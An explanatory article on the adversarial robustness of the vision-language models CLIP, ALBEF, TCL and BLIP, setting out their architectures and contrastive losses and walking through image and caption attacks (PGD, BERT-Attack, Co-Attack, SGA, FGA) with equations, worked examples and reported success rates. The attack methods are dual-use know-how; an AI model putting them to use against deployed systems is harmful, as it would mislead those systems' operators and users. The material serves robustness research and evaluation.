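# Adversarial robustness of CLIP, ALBEF, BLIP and TCL, and what it shows about multimodal pretraining

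## What are CLIP, ALBEF, TCL and BLIP, and what is an attack on them?

CLIP, ALBEF, TCL and BLIP are neural networks that link images with text. Given a photograph and a caption, each one scores how well they match. People use these scores to search photos by description and to classify images, and they also use the networks to build systems that answer questions about pictures. OpenAI published CLIP in early 2021. Salesforce Research followed with ALBEF that summer and BLIP in January 2022, and a group from the University of Texas at Arlington and Amazon published TCL a month later. All four were developed through vision-language pretraining (VLP), which means training a model on millions of captioned images before adapting it to a particular task.

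An adversarial attack on one of these models is a small, deliberate change to an image or caption that makes the model misjudge the pair, though a person would barely notice the change, if at all. All four models are vulnerable, some more than others. Their training objectives differ, which might explain the differences in vulnerability, but the models also differ in several other ways, so a comparison between them doesn't by itself show that the training method is the cause.

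These four models are old, but researchers still test new attacks on them. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe all four as representative choices because their architectures and training objectives differ.

### Encoders, embeddings and attention

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Training makes the embeddings of inputs with related meanings point in similar directions. The usual measure of this similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If an image encoder and a text encoder produce embeddings in the same space, comparing a photo with a sentence takes one dot product of their embeddings.

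Most of the encoders here are transformers, which process a sequence of tokens. In text, the tokens are words and fragments of words. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. ViT-B/16 is the "base" size with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 256 by 256 pixel image becomes 256 patches and a 384 by 384 pixel image becomes 576. The encoder also processes an extra summary token, whose final embedding represents the whole image or sentence.

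In each layer, self-attention lets every token take in information from the other tokens in its sequence. Cross-attention lets the tokens of one sequence take in information from another sequence. Each word token produces a query vector, and each image patch produces a key vector and a value vector. The match between the query and a patch's key sets the weight for that patch. The weights are scaled to sum to one, and the word token takes in the weighted sum of the patches' values. After a few such layers, the token for "red" carries information about which parts of the picture are red.

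The main structural difference among the four models is whether they have cross-attention. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) named the two designs "aligned" and "fused". An aligned model, such as CLIP, has only separate image and text encoders. A fused model, such as ALBEF or TCL, adds a fusion encoder that combines image and text features through cross-attention and outputs a joint embedding of the pair. BLIP is also a fused model.

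### CLIP and the contrastive loss

CLIP is the simplest of the four. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which an image encoder and a text encoder each end in a linear projection into a shared space, and nothing else connects them. The team gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 query terms, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query so that common subjects would not dominate. Both encoders started from random weights.

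The first attempt was a network that generated each image's caption. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted only which words the caption contained. Replacing that baseline's objective with a contrastive one made learning about four times more efficient. CLIP is therefore trained to match each caption to its image within a batch of 32,768 pairs, rather than to generate captions.

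The loss that enforces this is the image-text contrastive loss (ITC), and all four models use some form of it. Take a batch of N pairs and write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image i and caption j. For each image, a softmax turns its similarities with all the captions into probabilities, and for each caption another softmax does the same over all the images:

$$p^{\text{i2t}}_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}, \qquad p^{\text{t2i}}_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{kj}/\tau)}$$

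The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that fall on the true pairs, in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ITC}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln p^{\text{i2t}}_{ii} + \ln p^{\text{t2i}}_{ii}\right]$$

The temperature τ controls how sharply the softmax favours the largest similarity. CLIP learns it during training, from a starting value of 0.07.

Three pairs with made-up similarities are enough to see the loss at work.

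| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bus" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Photo of the bus | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Photo of the soup | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Let τ be 0.1. The bus photo's row then gives exponentials of 1, 5 and 4, which are 2.7, 148.4 and 54.6, so its own caption gets a probability of 148.4/205.7, or 0.72. The dog photo's caption gets 0.94 and the soup photo's gets 0.67. The average negative logarithm of the three is 0.27. Down the columns, the correct photos for the dog and bus captions get 0.96 and 0.91, but the soup photo gets only 0.26 because the soup caption is closer to the bus photo. The average negative logarithm in this direction is 0.49, and the loss is the mean of the two averages, 0.38. If training reduces the similarity between the bus photo and the soup caption from 0.4 to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.15.

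The same table illustrates R@1, the standard measure of retrieval, which is the share of queries whose top-ranked result is correct. With photos as queries (text retrieval, TR), each photo's own caption ranks first, so R@1 is 100%. With captions as queries (image retrieval, IR), the bus photo ranks first for the soup caption, so R@1 is 67%. R@5 and R@10 are the shares of queries with a correct result among the top five or ten.

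CLIP is a family of eight models. Five use ResNets, an older, convolutional kind of image network, and three use vision transformers. When Radford and colleagues report a result for "CLIP" without naming a model, they mean the largest transformer, ViT-L/14, after an extra pass through the data at 336 pixels. Attack papers mostly use smaller CLIP models. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used ViT-B/16, which takes 224-pixel images, and ResNet-101.

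### ALBEF

CLIP encodes the whole image and the whole caption as one vector each before comparing them, so it never relates individual words to individual patches. This is enough for search, but it limits tasks such as answering questions about a picture. Earlier models did combine words and image regions, but the word and image features lay in unrelated spaces, so the fusion encoder had to learn from scratch how to relate them. *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) combines the two approaches by first aligning images and captions with a contrastive loss, as CLIP does, and then fusing them.

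ALBEF's image encoder is a 12-layer ViT-B/16 that starts from weights trained on ImageNet. Its text and fusion encoders come from BERT, a 12-layer language model split in half. The first six layers process the caption alone. The last six form the fusion encoder, and each of them also uses cross-attention to the image patches.

The ITC loss acts on the two separate encoders. ALBEF trains in batches of 512, far smaller than CLIP's, so it keeps a queue of the 65,536 most recent embeddings to serve as wrong answers. Two other losses act on the fusion encoder.

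The first is image-text matching (ITM). The fusion encoder takes one image and one caption, and a small classifier on top outputs the probability that they belong together. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a true pair and 2.30 for a false one. Random false pairs would be too easy, so ALBEF draws hard ones from the batch, with probability proportional to their contrastive similarity. In the table above, the bus photo would get the soup caption as its false partner about 95% of the time.

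The second is masked language modelling (MLM), which comes from BERT. Training hides 15% of the caption's tokens, and the model learns to predict them from the remaining words and the image. For example, if the hidden word in "a ___ bus" is a colour, the model needs the image to predict it.

Web captions are a problem for all these losses because they often leave out what the photo shows, and a caption from another pair may describe it just as well. The ITC loss counts that second caption as entirely wrong. ALBEF addresses this with momentum distillation. During training, it keeps a copy of the model whose weights are a moving average of the model's own (99.5% old value, 0.5% new at each step). The copy's softened probabilities serve as a second set of targets, weighted 0.4 against 0.6 for the original labels, so the loss penalizes plausible alternatives less.

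Li and colleagues tested these parts one at a time on Flickr30K, a set of photographs with human-written captions, using its 1,000 test images. With ITM and MLM alone, the average of R@1, R@5 and R@10 for text retrieval was 93.96. Adding ITC raised it to 96.55, and adding hard negatives and all the distillation brought it to 97.83. By this measure, the contrastive loss accounted for most of the improvement.

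The smaller training set has 4.0 million images in 5.1 million pairs, drawn from two web collections and two hand-annotated ones. The larger set adds Conceptual 12M, a noisier web collection, bringing the total to 14.1 million images. Pretraining uses 256-pixel crops, while fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training on data for one task, uses 384-pixel images.

### TCL

*Vision-Language Pre-Training with Triple Contrastive Learning* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2022) introduced TCL, which keeps ALBEF's encoders layer for layer, along with ITM and masked language modelling, but changes the contrastive part of training. ITC pulls each image towards its caption, but nothing in it keeps two similar images close to each other. If a caption mentions a man but not his clothes, training only to match captions does little to make the encoder represent the clothes.

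TCL therefore has three contrastive losses. One is ITC, here between a caption and randomly altered versions of its image. Another compares images with images and text with text. For images, two altered versions of the same photo, with different crops, colours or blur, count as a true pair, and versions of different photos count as a false pair. For text, the same sentence goes through the encoder twice with different units switched off at random, and the two outputs should be similar.

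The third loss trains the summary embedding of one version of an image to match the embeddings of local regions in the other version more closely than those of regions in other images. TCL averages the 256 patches into 16 regions for this. It does the same matching between a sentence and its words. The loss is meant to stop a few noisy patches from dominating the summary. The total loss is the unweighted sum of these three losses, ITM and MLM.

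ALBEF and TCL alter their training images differently, which might matter for robustness. ALBEF leaves colour changes out of its standard set of alterations because captions often mention colour. TCL includes colour jitter and random greyscale, which train its image encoder to keep an embedding stable when the pixels change. These changes are random, though, while an attacker picks the most damaging change available.

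Without fine-tuning on Flickr30K, adding TCL's within-modality loss raised ALBEF's R@1 for text retrieval on that dataset from 90.5 to 92.1, and adding the local loss as well raised it to 93.0. After fine-tuning, the gap almost closes, with ALBEF at 94.3 and TCL at 94.9, a difference of six photos in a thousand. In *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability Regarding Unimodal Models and Vision-Language Pre-training*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) accordingly treat the two as one architecture with differences in the details of the contrastive loss. Of the four models, ALBEF and TCL come closest to a controlled comparison.

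TCL's main version is trained on the same 4.0 million images and 5.1 million pairs as the ALBEF version with less training data, at the same resolutions. The paper reports a version trained on the larger collection only as a side experiment, without the local loss or the stronger alterations.

### BLIP

CLIP's developers dropped caption-writing as a training method because they found it too slow. BLIP uses it again, and can both write captions and judge whether they match an image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, calls BLIP a canonical example of a framework that unifies the two abilities.

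The image encoder in Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BLIP*, is again a ViT, by default the ViT-B/16. The text side is one transformer with three modes. In the first it reads the caption alone, for the ITC loss. In the second, each block gains a cross-attention layer to the image, and the model learns ITM with hard negatives chosen as in ALBEF; this mode is BLIP's fusion encoder. In the third it works as a decoder, where each word can draw only on the words before it and on the image, and it learns to write the caption one word at a time. The loss for that is the negative log-probability of each correct next word:

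$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_{t}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}, I)$$

This captioning loss takes the place of masked language modelling. The encoder and the decoder share all their weights except the self-attention layers.

BLIP and ALBEF are both fused models, but they fuse text and images differently. ALBEF processes a caption alone in six layers, then with the image in six more. BLIP uses the same layers to process a caption alone or with the image, and when cross-attention is on, it includes the image from the first block.

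BLIP also introduced a way to improve the training data. Web captions often describe the picture poorly: one photo of birds over a lake was captioned "from bridge near my house". A model was first pretrained on such data, and two copies of it were then fine-tuned on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with about five human-written captions each. One copy, the captioner, wrote a new caption for every web image. For the bird photo, it wrote "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset". The other copy, the filter, removed any web or generated caption that its matching classifier judged not to fit the image. A new model was then trained on the remaining captions and the human-written ones.

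With 14 million images, this raised R@1 for text retrieval on COCO from 78.4 to 80.6. The cleaned set contains more texts than the original, 24.7 million against 15.3 million, so the gain might have come from longer training. Li and colleagues tested this by repeating the original captions until there were as many texts as in the cleaned set. R@1 was then 78.3, so the gain came from the better captions. This complicates comparisons between models, because BLIP and ALBEF can train on the same 14 million images but different texts.

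A larger version of BLIP adds 115 million images from LAION, another web collection, for a total of 129 million. Pretraining uses 224-pixel crops, and fine-tuning for retrieval uses 384-pixel images.

### How each model retrieves

Attacks are usually tested on image-text retrieval, partly because all the models can do it. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, CLIP could do only retrieval. TCL could also judge whether a picture supports a statement, and ALBEF could do that as well as locate objects from a description.

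To find a caption for a photo, CLIP embeds the photo and every caption in the collection, ranks the captions by their cosine similarity to the photo, and picks the highest-ranked one.

ALBEF and TCL begin the same way, with embeddings from the two separate encoders, but use the similarities only to shortlist the k best candidates. The fusion encoder then processes each candidate together with the photo, and the matching score from ITM decides the final order. BLIP does this too, with k set to 128 on Flickr30K and 256 on COCO. Flickr30K's test set has 1,000 photos and 5,000 captions, so scoring every pair would take five million passes through the fusion encoder. Shortlisting 128 captions per photo cuts this to 128,000.

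Re-ranking also improves the results. When ALBEF ranked Flickr30K by similarity alone, Li and colleagues measured an average recall of 97.30 for text retrieval and 90.95 for image retrieval. Re-ranking with the matching score raised these to 98.57 and 93.99, and doubling k from 128 to 256 barely changed them.

An attack on a fused model can therefore succeed at either of two stages. It can push the correct caption out of the shortlist, so that the fusion encoder never scores it, or it can leave the caption on the shortlist but cause another one to get a higher matching score. CLIP has only the first ranking, so an attack on it has to succeed there.

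### The four models side by side

| Model | Architecture | Pretraining objectives | Pretraining data | Image size, pretraining / fine-tuning | Usual checkpoint in attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Aligned: image encoder and text encoder | ITC | 400M pairs | 224 px (ViT-B/16) / none | ViT-B/16 or ResNet-101 |
| ALBEF | Fused: ViT-B/16, 6-layer text encoder, 6-layer fusion encoder | ITC, ITM, MLM, with momentum distillation | 4.0M images (5.1M pairs) or 14.1M images | 256 / 384 px | Fine-tuned for retrieval; R@1 is 94.3 (4M) or 95.9 (14M) |
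| TCL | Fused: same encoders as ALBEF | ITC, within-modality and local-global contrastive losses, ITM, MLM | 4.0M images (5.1M pairs) | 256 / 384 px | Fine-tuned for retrieval; R@1 is 94.9 |
| BLIP | Fused: ViT-B/16, one text transformer with cross-attention on or off, plus decoder | ITC, ITM, captioning loss | 14M or 129M images, with caption filtering | 224 / 384 px | ViT-B/16, fine-tuned for retrieval; R@1 is 96.6 (14M) or 97.3 (129M) |

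The R@1 values are for text retrieval on Flickr30K without any attack. They can help identify which version of a model a paper used. The code repository for Salesforce Research's *Align before Fuse* (2021) offers ALBEF pretrained on either 4 or 14 million images, so the name "ALBEF" alone does not identify the version, and attack papers do not always report the amount of data correctly. An R@1 of 95.9 suggests the 14-million-image version, and 94.3 suggests the 4-million-image version.

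The ALBEF and TCL papers give slightly different sizes for the larger collection, 14.1 million and 14.97 million images. Almost all of the difference comes from Conceptual 12M, of which ALBEF's team had 10.06 million images and TCL's had 10.97 million. The ALBEF paper notes that some of the web links had gone dead.

CLIP's scores are harder to compare with the others. Both Salesforce papers list CLIP with a "zero-shot" R@1 of 88.0 on Flickr30K, next to 94.1 for the larger ALBEF. The 88.0 comes from OpenAI's paper, so it is presumably the score of the large 336-pixel model, not of the ViT-B/16 that attack papers use. "Zero-shot" also means something different for ALBEF, TCL and BLIP, which have already been fine-tuned on COCO, though not on Flickr30K.

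The models differ in data, image size and fine-tuning as well as in objective and architecture, and any of these differences could affect how well a model resists attack.

### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to make a model fail. "Slightly" needs a definition, and the perturbation budget ε supplies it. For an image x with perturbation δ, the rule is

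$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

which means that no single pixel value may change by more than ε. Zhang and colleagues set it at 2/255. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so every value may move by at most two steps, far too little to see. But the attacker may move all of them at once, and an image of 384 by 384 pixels has 442,368. For captions the budget is a number of words, typically one.

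Zheng and colleagues give several reasons for focusing on images. Pixels vary continuously, so an attacker can compute which direction of change most worsens the model's performance, whereas words can only be swapped whole. Swapping a word may also change the sentence's meaning, in which case a different answer from the model is not a mistake.

Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access, including to the weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks full access, so they commonly build the adversarial example on a source model they can access and then try it on the target. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this setup. An attack's transfer from the source to the target is how often this works.

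Most attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that misleads the model on most images, including ones the attacker has never seen. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Huang and Bai, 2024) presents such patterns, designed to work across several models.

The usual score for an attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of originally correct answers that the attack turns wrong. Suppose an attacker alters the bus photo from the earlier example so that its similarity with "a red bus" falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and no other similarity changes. The soup caption now ranks first for that photo. One of the three correct answers in text retrieval has become wrong, so the ASR there is 33%. The ASR for image retrieval is 0%, because the correct photos still rank first for the dog and bus captions,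 and the result for the soup caption was already wrong before the attack.

*Feedback-based Modal Mutual Search for Attacking Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) defines ASR as the percentage of successful adversarial examples, which leaves open whether an answer that was wrong before the attack counts as a success. If it did, the image-retrieval figure in the example would also be 33%.

Ranking models by ASR can also give a different order from ranking them by accuracy under attack. Suppose an attack lowers one model's R@1 from 96 to 48 and another's from 80 to 44. The first model has lost 50% of its correct answers and the second 45%, so the second is more robust by ASR, but the first still gets more queries right.

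## How are images and captions altered to mislead these models?

Comparisons of these models mostly use five attack methods: PGD, BERT-Attack, Co-Attack, SGA and FGA. All five date from 2024 or earlier and newer attacks outperform them, but researchers still use them as baselines and build on them. PGD alters images and BERT-Attack alters captions. Co-Attack and SGA alter both, while FGA uses captions to guide changes to the image.

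### PGD on an embedding

An attack on an ordinary image classifier starts from a label. If the photo shows a bus, the classifier gives "bus" a probability, and the attacker changes the pixels to lower it. Retrieval has no such label, because the right answer is a caption. Zhang and colleagues therefore attack the embedding. They look for a perturbation δ, within the budget, that takes the image's embedding as far as possible from where it started:

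$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(E_I(x+\delta),\, E_I(x)\big)$$

Here $E_I$ is the image encoder and D measures how different two embeddings are. Zhang and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. An embedding isn't a probability distribution, so the attacker has to convert it into one first, usually with a softmax.

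Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for δ in small steps. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of D, which shows for every pixel value whether raising it would increase or decrease D. Every value then moves by the same small amount α in the direction that increases D. If this takes a value past the budget, the attacker clips it back:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} D\big)\Big)$$

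A second clip keeps the pixels within the valid range for an image. The formula uses only the sign of the gradient because the budget limits each pixel value separately. Even a value that matters little can change by the full amount without reducing how much the others can change.

With a budget of 2 and a step of 0.5, a pixel value that starts at 100 climbs to 102 if the gradient is positive four times in a row. It then stays there until the gradient turns negative.

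The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image. At the clean image, D is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and gives no direction. The random noise affects which way the embedding then moves.

### BERT-Attack

PGD doesn't work on captions, because there is nothing halfway between "bus" and "van". Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, replace the gradient with a search over words. They designed the method for text classifiers, and it starts by finding the words that matter most. The attacker hides each word w of a sentence S in turn and measures how far the classifier's score for the correct label, $o_y$, falls:

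$$I_w = o_y(S) - o_y(S_{\setminus w})$$

BERT then supplies replacements for the most important word. It processes the whole sentence, with that word still visible, and outputs a list of words that would fit in its position. Hiding the word would lose too much of the meaning. For example, if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. The attacker tries the candidates and stops if one changes the classifier's answer. If none does, the attacker keeps the candidate that lowers the score the most and moves on to the next word.

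Attacks on vision-language models use the same search, but they have no label score to lower. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how they usually use the caption's embedding instead. The attacker replaces each word in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and picks the word whose removal changes the embedding most, again measured by KL divergence. From BERT's candidates to replace that word, the attacker keeps the one that moves the caption's embedding furthest from the original caption's or, in some attacks, from the image's.

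The new caption may no longer be true. In "a red bus", the most important word is probably "bus", and BERT's candidates to replace it could well include "truck". The original method does little to prevent this. Li and colleagues filter out antonyms only for sentiment classification, and an antonym filter would not stop "bus" from becoming "truck".

Their own measurements suggest that captions are hard to alter without changing their meaning. They used a separate sentence encoder to score how similar each attacked text was to the original. Film reviews scored 0.86, but the premises of SNLI, a reasoning dataset, which are captions from Flickr30K, scored only 0.55. The attack had changed about one word in eleven in those premises, which is close to replacing one word in a typical caption. Some caption attacks on retrieval therefore probably succeed because the altered caption no longer describes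 the photo.

### Choosing the attack point

In a fused model, the attacker can target the image embedding, the caption embedding, or the joint embedding that the fusion encoder outputs. Each embedding is a sequence of vectors, one per token, and the attacker can target either the full sequence or only the summary token, [CLS].

Zhang and colleagues altered the image, the caption or both for each type of embedding they targeted, for a total of 12 settings. CLIP has only three settings, because it has no fused embedding and its ResNet version has no [CLS] token to target separately.

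To attack the fused embedding, the attacker puts the fusion encoder $E_F$ into the objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\Big(E_F\big(E_I(x+\delta),\,E_T(t)\big),\; E_F\big(E_I(x),\,E_T(t)\big)\Big)$$

where $E_T$ is the text encoder and t the caption. The gradient now runs back through the fusion encoder and then the image encoder before it reaches the pixels.

The choice of which embeddings to attack matters because the two stages of retrieval use different outputs. ALBEF makes its shortlist from the [CLS] embeddings alone, while the cross-attention in its fusion encoder uses every patch. An attack that moves only the image's [CLS] embedding can push the right caption off the shortlist but leave most of the patch information intact for the fusion encoder. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found that image attacks on ALBEF worked better against the full sequence, while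 caption attacks worked better against [CLS].

### Co-Attack

Changing both the image and the caption gives an attacker more ways to mislead the model, but the two changes can cancel out if they are made separately. Zhang and colleagues give an example from visual entailment, where the model decides whether a photo supports a statement. Changing the image alone made ALBEF switch from "entailment" to "contradiction". When they also changed the text without accounting for the image change, the attack failed.

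The reason is geometric. In a fused model, both changes move the same joint embedding. Suppose each moves it by a distance of 1, with an angle β between the two directions. The combined shift then has length

$$\|\delta_{\text{image}} + \delta_{\text{text}}\| = 2\cos(\beta/2)$$

which is 1.73 at 60°, 1 at 120° and 0.52 at 150°. Beyond 120°, the two changes together move the embedding less than either would alone. When Zhang and colleagues computed the changes separately, the angles were spread over the whole range from 0° to 180°.

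In an aligned model, the attacker wants to increase the distance between the image's embedding and the caption's. If both embeddings move in the same direction, they stay close together and the model still matches the image to the caption. The attacker therefore wants a large angle between the two shifts in an aligned model, but a small one in a fused model.

Co-Attack, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, coordinates the changes by making them in order. BERT-Attack alters the caption first and PGD then alters the image to suit the new caption. This order makes sense because an attacker can adjust pixels finely to suit a new word, but can't adjust a word to suit new pixels. For a fused model, writing x′ and t′ for the altered image and caption and $E_F(x,t)$ for the joint embedding of a pair, the image objective is

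$$\max_{x'}\; D\big(E_F(x',t'),\,E_F(x,t')\big) + \lambda\, D\big(E_F(x',t'),\,E_F(x,t)\big)$$

Without the term weighted by λ, this is the ordinary image attack run with the altered caption. The weighted term measures the total shift from the clean pair to the altered pair, so it favors image changes that add to the effect of the new word.

For an aligned model the objective is

$$\max_{x'}\; D\big(E_I(x'),\,E_I(x)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(E_I(x'),\,E_T(t')\big)$$

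This moves the image away from both its own clean embedding and the altered caption. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 3 in both objectives, though any value from 1 to 5 gave similar results. When Co-Attack was applied to a fused model, most angles between the two shifts were below 90°.

### Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA)

Co-Attack uses one caption per image, but each photo in Flickr30K has five captions, and text retrieval succeeds if any of them ranks first. An image moved away from one caption may still be close to another, particularly in a different model. Lu and colleagues looked at images that Co-Attack had separated from all their captions in ALBEF. In the other models they tested, 41% to 51% of these images still matched a caption the attack had not used.

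SGA therefore takes all of a photo's captions, about five, along with copies of the photo at several sizes, and works in three steps.

1. For each caption $t_i$, BERT-Attack finds the word replacement that makes the caption least similar to the clean image.
2. PGD alters the image so that its copies, at all sizes, are as dissimilar as possible from all the altered captions:

$$x' = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_{i}\sum_{s \in S} \cos\big(E_T(t'_i),\, E_I(r_s(x'))\big)$$

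3. BERT-Attack starts again from the original caption and finds the word replacement that makes it least similar to the altered image.

The function $r_s$ resizes the image by a factor s. Lu and colleagues set s to 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5, and add a little random noise to each copy. With five captions and five sizes, every step of PGD lowers the sum of 25 similarities. A pattern that depends on the exact position of each pixel would lose its effect at most of these sizes, so the attack tends to produce patterns that still work after resizing.

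Although the extra captions were the motivation for SGA, using several image sizes contributed more to its success. Lu and colleagues built attacks on ALBEF and tested them on text retrieval with TCL. The full method had a success rate of 45.9%, compared with 40.0% when it used a single caption and 34.0% when it used all the captions but only the original image size.

The order of the steps made almost no difference. The image-text-image order gave 45.8%, compared with 45.4% for text-image-text in the same test. Ren and colleagues argue that the third step is harmful because repeating the text attack fits it too closely to the source model.

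SGA and Co-Attack also target different embeddings. When Lu and colleagues compare them on ALBEF and TCL, Co-Attack targets the fused embedding, while SGA targets only the outputs of the separate image and text encoders. The gap between the two methods' results may therefore come partly from this difference as well as from SGA's use of sets.

### Feature Guidance Attack (FGA)

SGA moves the image away from its captions, but its objective doesn't include any of the wrong captions that could take their place. FGA, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds them. To explain why this helps, they compare two losses that an attacker could maximise. One is "feature deviation", which simply moves the image away from its clean embedding:

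$$L_{\text{dev}} = -E_I(x')\cdot E_I(x), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{dev}}}{\partial E_I(x')} = -E_I(x)$$

The gradient points directly away from the clean embedding, whatever captions lie around it.

The other loss, "feature guidance", needs a set of caption embeddings $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_m$. For an image whose correct caption is number y, it is

$$L_{\text{gui}} = -\ln \frac{\exp\big(E_I(x')\cdot\omega_y\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(E_I(x')\cdot\omega_j\big)}$$

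If an image has several correct captions, the loss is the average over them. This loss is the image-to-text part of the ITC loss for one image, with the temperature set to 1, so the attacker maximises much the same quantity that pretraining minimised.

Write $p_j$ for the softmax probability of caption j. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{gui}}}{\partial E_I(x')} = -\omega_y + \sum_j p_j\,\omega_j = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j\,(\omega_j - \omega_y)$$

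where the last form follows because the probabilities add up to one. Each difference $\omega_j - \omega_y$ is an arrow from the correct caption to a wrong one, and its weight is the probability of that wrong caption. The captions nearest to the image have the largest weights, so the image moves away from its own caption and mainly towards the closest wrong one. That is usually the easiest mistake to cause.

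#### An example in two dimensions

Suppose embeddings are arrows of length 1 in a plane. The photo of the bus points at 0°. Its caption, "a red bus", is at 20°. "A bowl of soup" is at −30° and "a dog on a beach" is at 100°. Within the budget, the attacker can turn the photo's arrow by at most 10°.

With feature deviation the gradient is (−1, 0). This shortens the arrow without turning it, and since cosine similarity ignores length, the ranking stays the same. To make the photo less similar to its clean embedding, the attack has to turn the arrow, but the loss gives no reason to turn it one way rather than the other:

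| Photo's direction | Similarity to clean photo | "a red bus" | "a bowl of soup" | "a dog on a beach" | Top caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (clean) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.87 | −0.17 | "a red bus" |
| +10° | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.00 | "a red bus" |
| −10° | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.94 | −0.34 | "a bowl of soup" |

An attack can reduce an image's similarity to the clean photo by the same amount whether it turns the image's embedding toward the correct caption or away from it. If the attack only maximizes deviation from the clean photo, it may therefore make the correct caption an even better match instead of making the model fail, depending on the random starting noise.

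For feature guidance, the softmax probabilities at the clean photo are 0.44 for the bus caption, 0.41 for the soup and 0.15 for the dog. The gradient is therefore

$$0.41\begin{pmatrix}-0.07\\-0.84\end{pmatrix} + 0.15\begin{pmatrix}-1.11\\0.64\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}-0.19\\-0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

Its vertical component is negative, so the arrow turns down towards the soup caption and the attack succeeds. The dog caption pulls in the opposite direction, but it is farther away and has less weight.

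Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so there are many more ways to move away from the clean embedding without changing the ranking much. Deviation attacks still do considerable damage, but guidance attacks do more. On CLIP, with the same budget, deviation lowered R@1 for text retrieval on Flickr30K from 81.5 to 25.6, and guidance lowered it to 0.0.

Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the attack moves images to the nearest wrong answer. They had CLIP sort photos from CIFAR-10, a set of small images, into ten categories. After the attack, CLIP nearly always chose the category it had ranked second for the clean photo.

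#### What FGA needs, and how it compares with SGA

FGA needs a set of captions to guide it, and its R@1 of 0.0 came from using every caption in the test set, which a real attacker might not have. When Zheng and colleagues used 1,000 sentences built from ImageNet's category names, R@1 was 11.5, and with the 80 object names from COCO it was 16.6. Both are lower than the 25.6 from deviation, so even rough guidance helps the attack.

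The improvement over SGA is much smaller. SGA already moves away from the correct caption, so FGA adds only the pull towards wrong captions. In the bus example, moving directly away from the correct caption would also turn the arrow downwards, because the caption lies above it.

To compare FGA more closely with SGA, Zheng and colleagues combined FGA with a text attack and resized images. This version, built on FGA-T ("T" for text), changes the captions first and then moves the image away from both the original and the altered captions, with no third step. When the attacker had full access to ALBEF, its success rate in text retrieval was 99.1%, compared with 97.4% for SGA.

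FGA can also target the fused embedding. For a task such as visual entailment, a small classifier on top of the fusion encoder has one weight vector for each possible answer. FGA uses these vectors in place of the captions and moves the fused embedding away from the correct answer's vector.

### The usual settings

Zhang and colleagues used the usual budgets of 2/255 for the image and one word per caption, ran PGD for ten steps, and chose each new word from ten candidates. Lu and colleagues kept these values, and Zheng and colleagues kept the same budgets and number of steps in their main comparisons. The step size is less consistent. Lu and colleagues used 0.5/255, which lets a pixel value cross its allowed range in eight steps. Zhang and colleagues reported 1.25 without a unit.

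Several steps are necessary because the gradient changes as the image changes. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of the number of steps on BEiT-3, another fused model, using FGA with ε at 2/255. R@1 for text retrieval fell from 96.3 before the attack to 27.3 after one step, 1.1 after three and 0.0 after seven.

At the same ε, an attacker can change more values when a model takes larger images. A 224-pixel image for CLIP has 150,528 values, while a 384-pixel image for ALBEF has almost three times as many.

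### What attacks from 2025 and 2026 change

Newer attacks still use PGD to move embeddings and BERT to replace words. Most of the changes are meant to make an attack work on models other than the one it was built on.

Several attacks vary the image more during the attack. *MAA* (2025) focuses on the image because image perturbations transfer especially poorly, and augments its fine, low-level detail. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025) shuffles local parts of the image.

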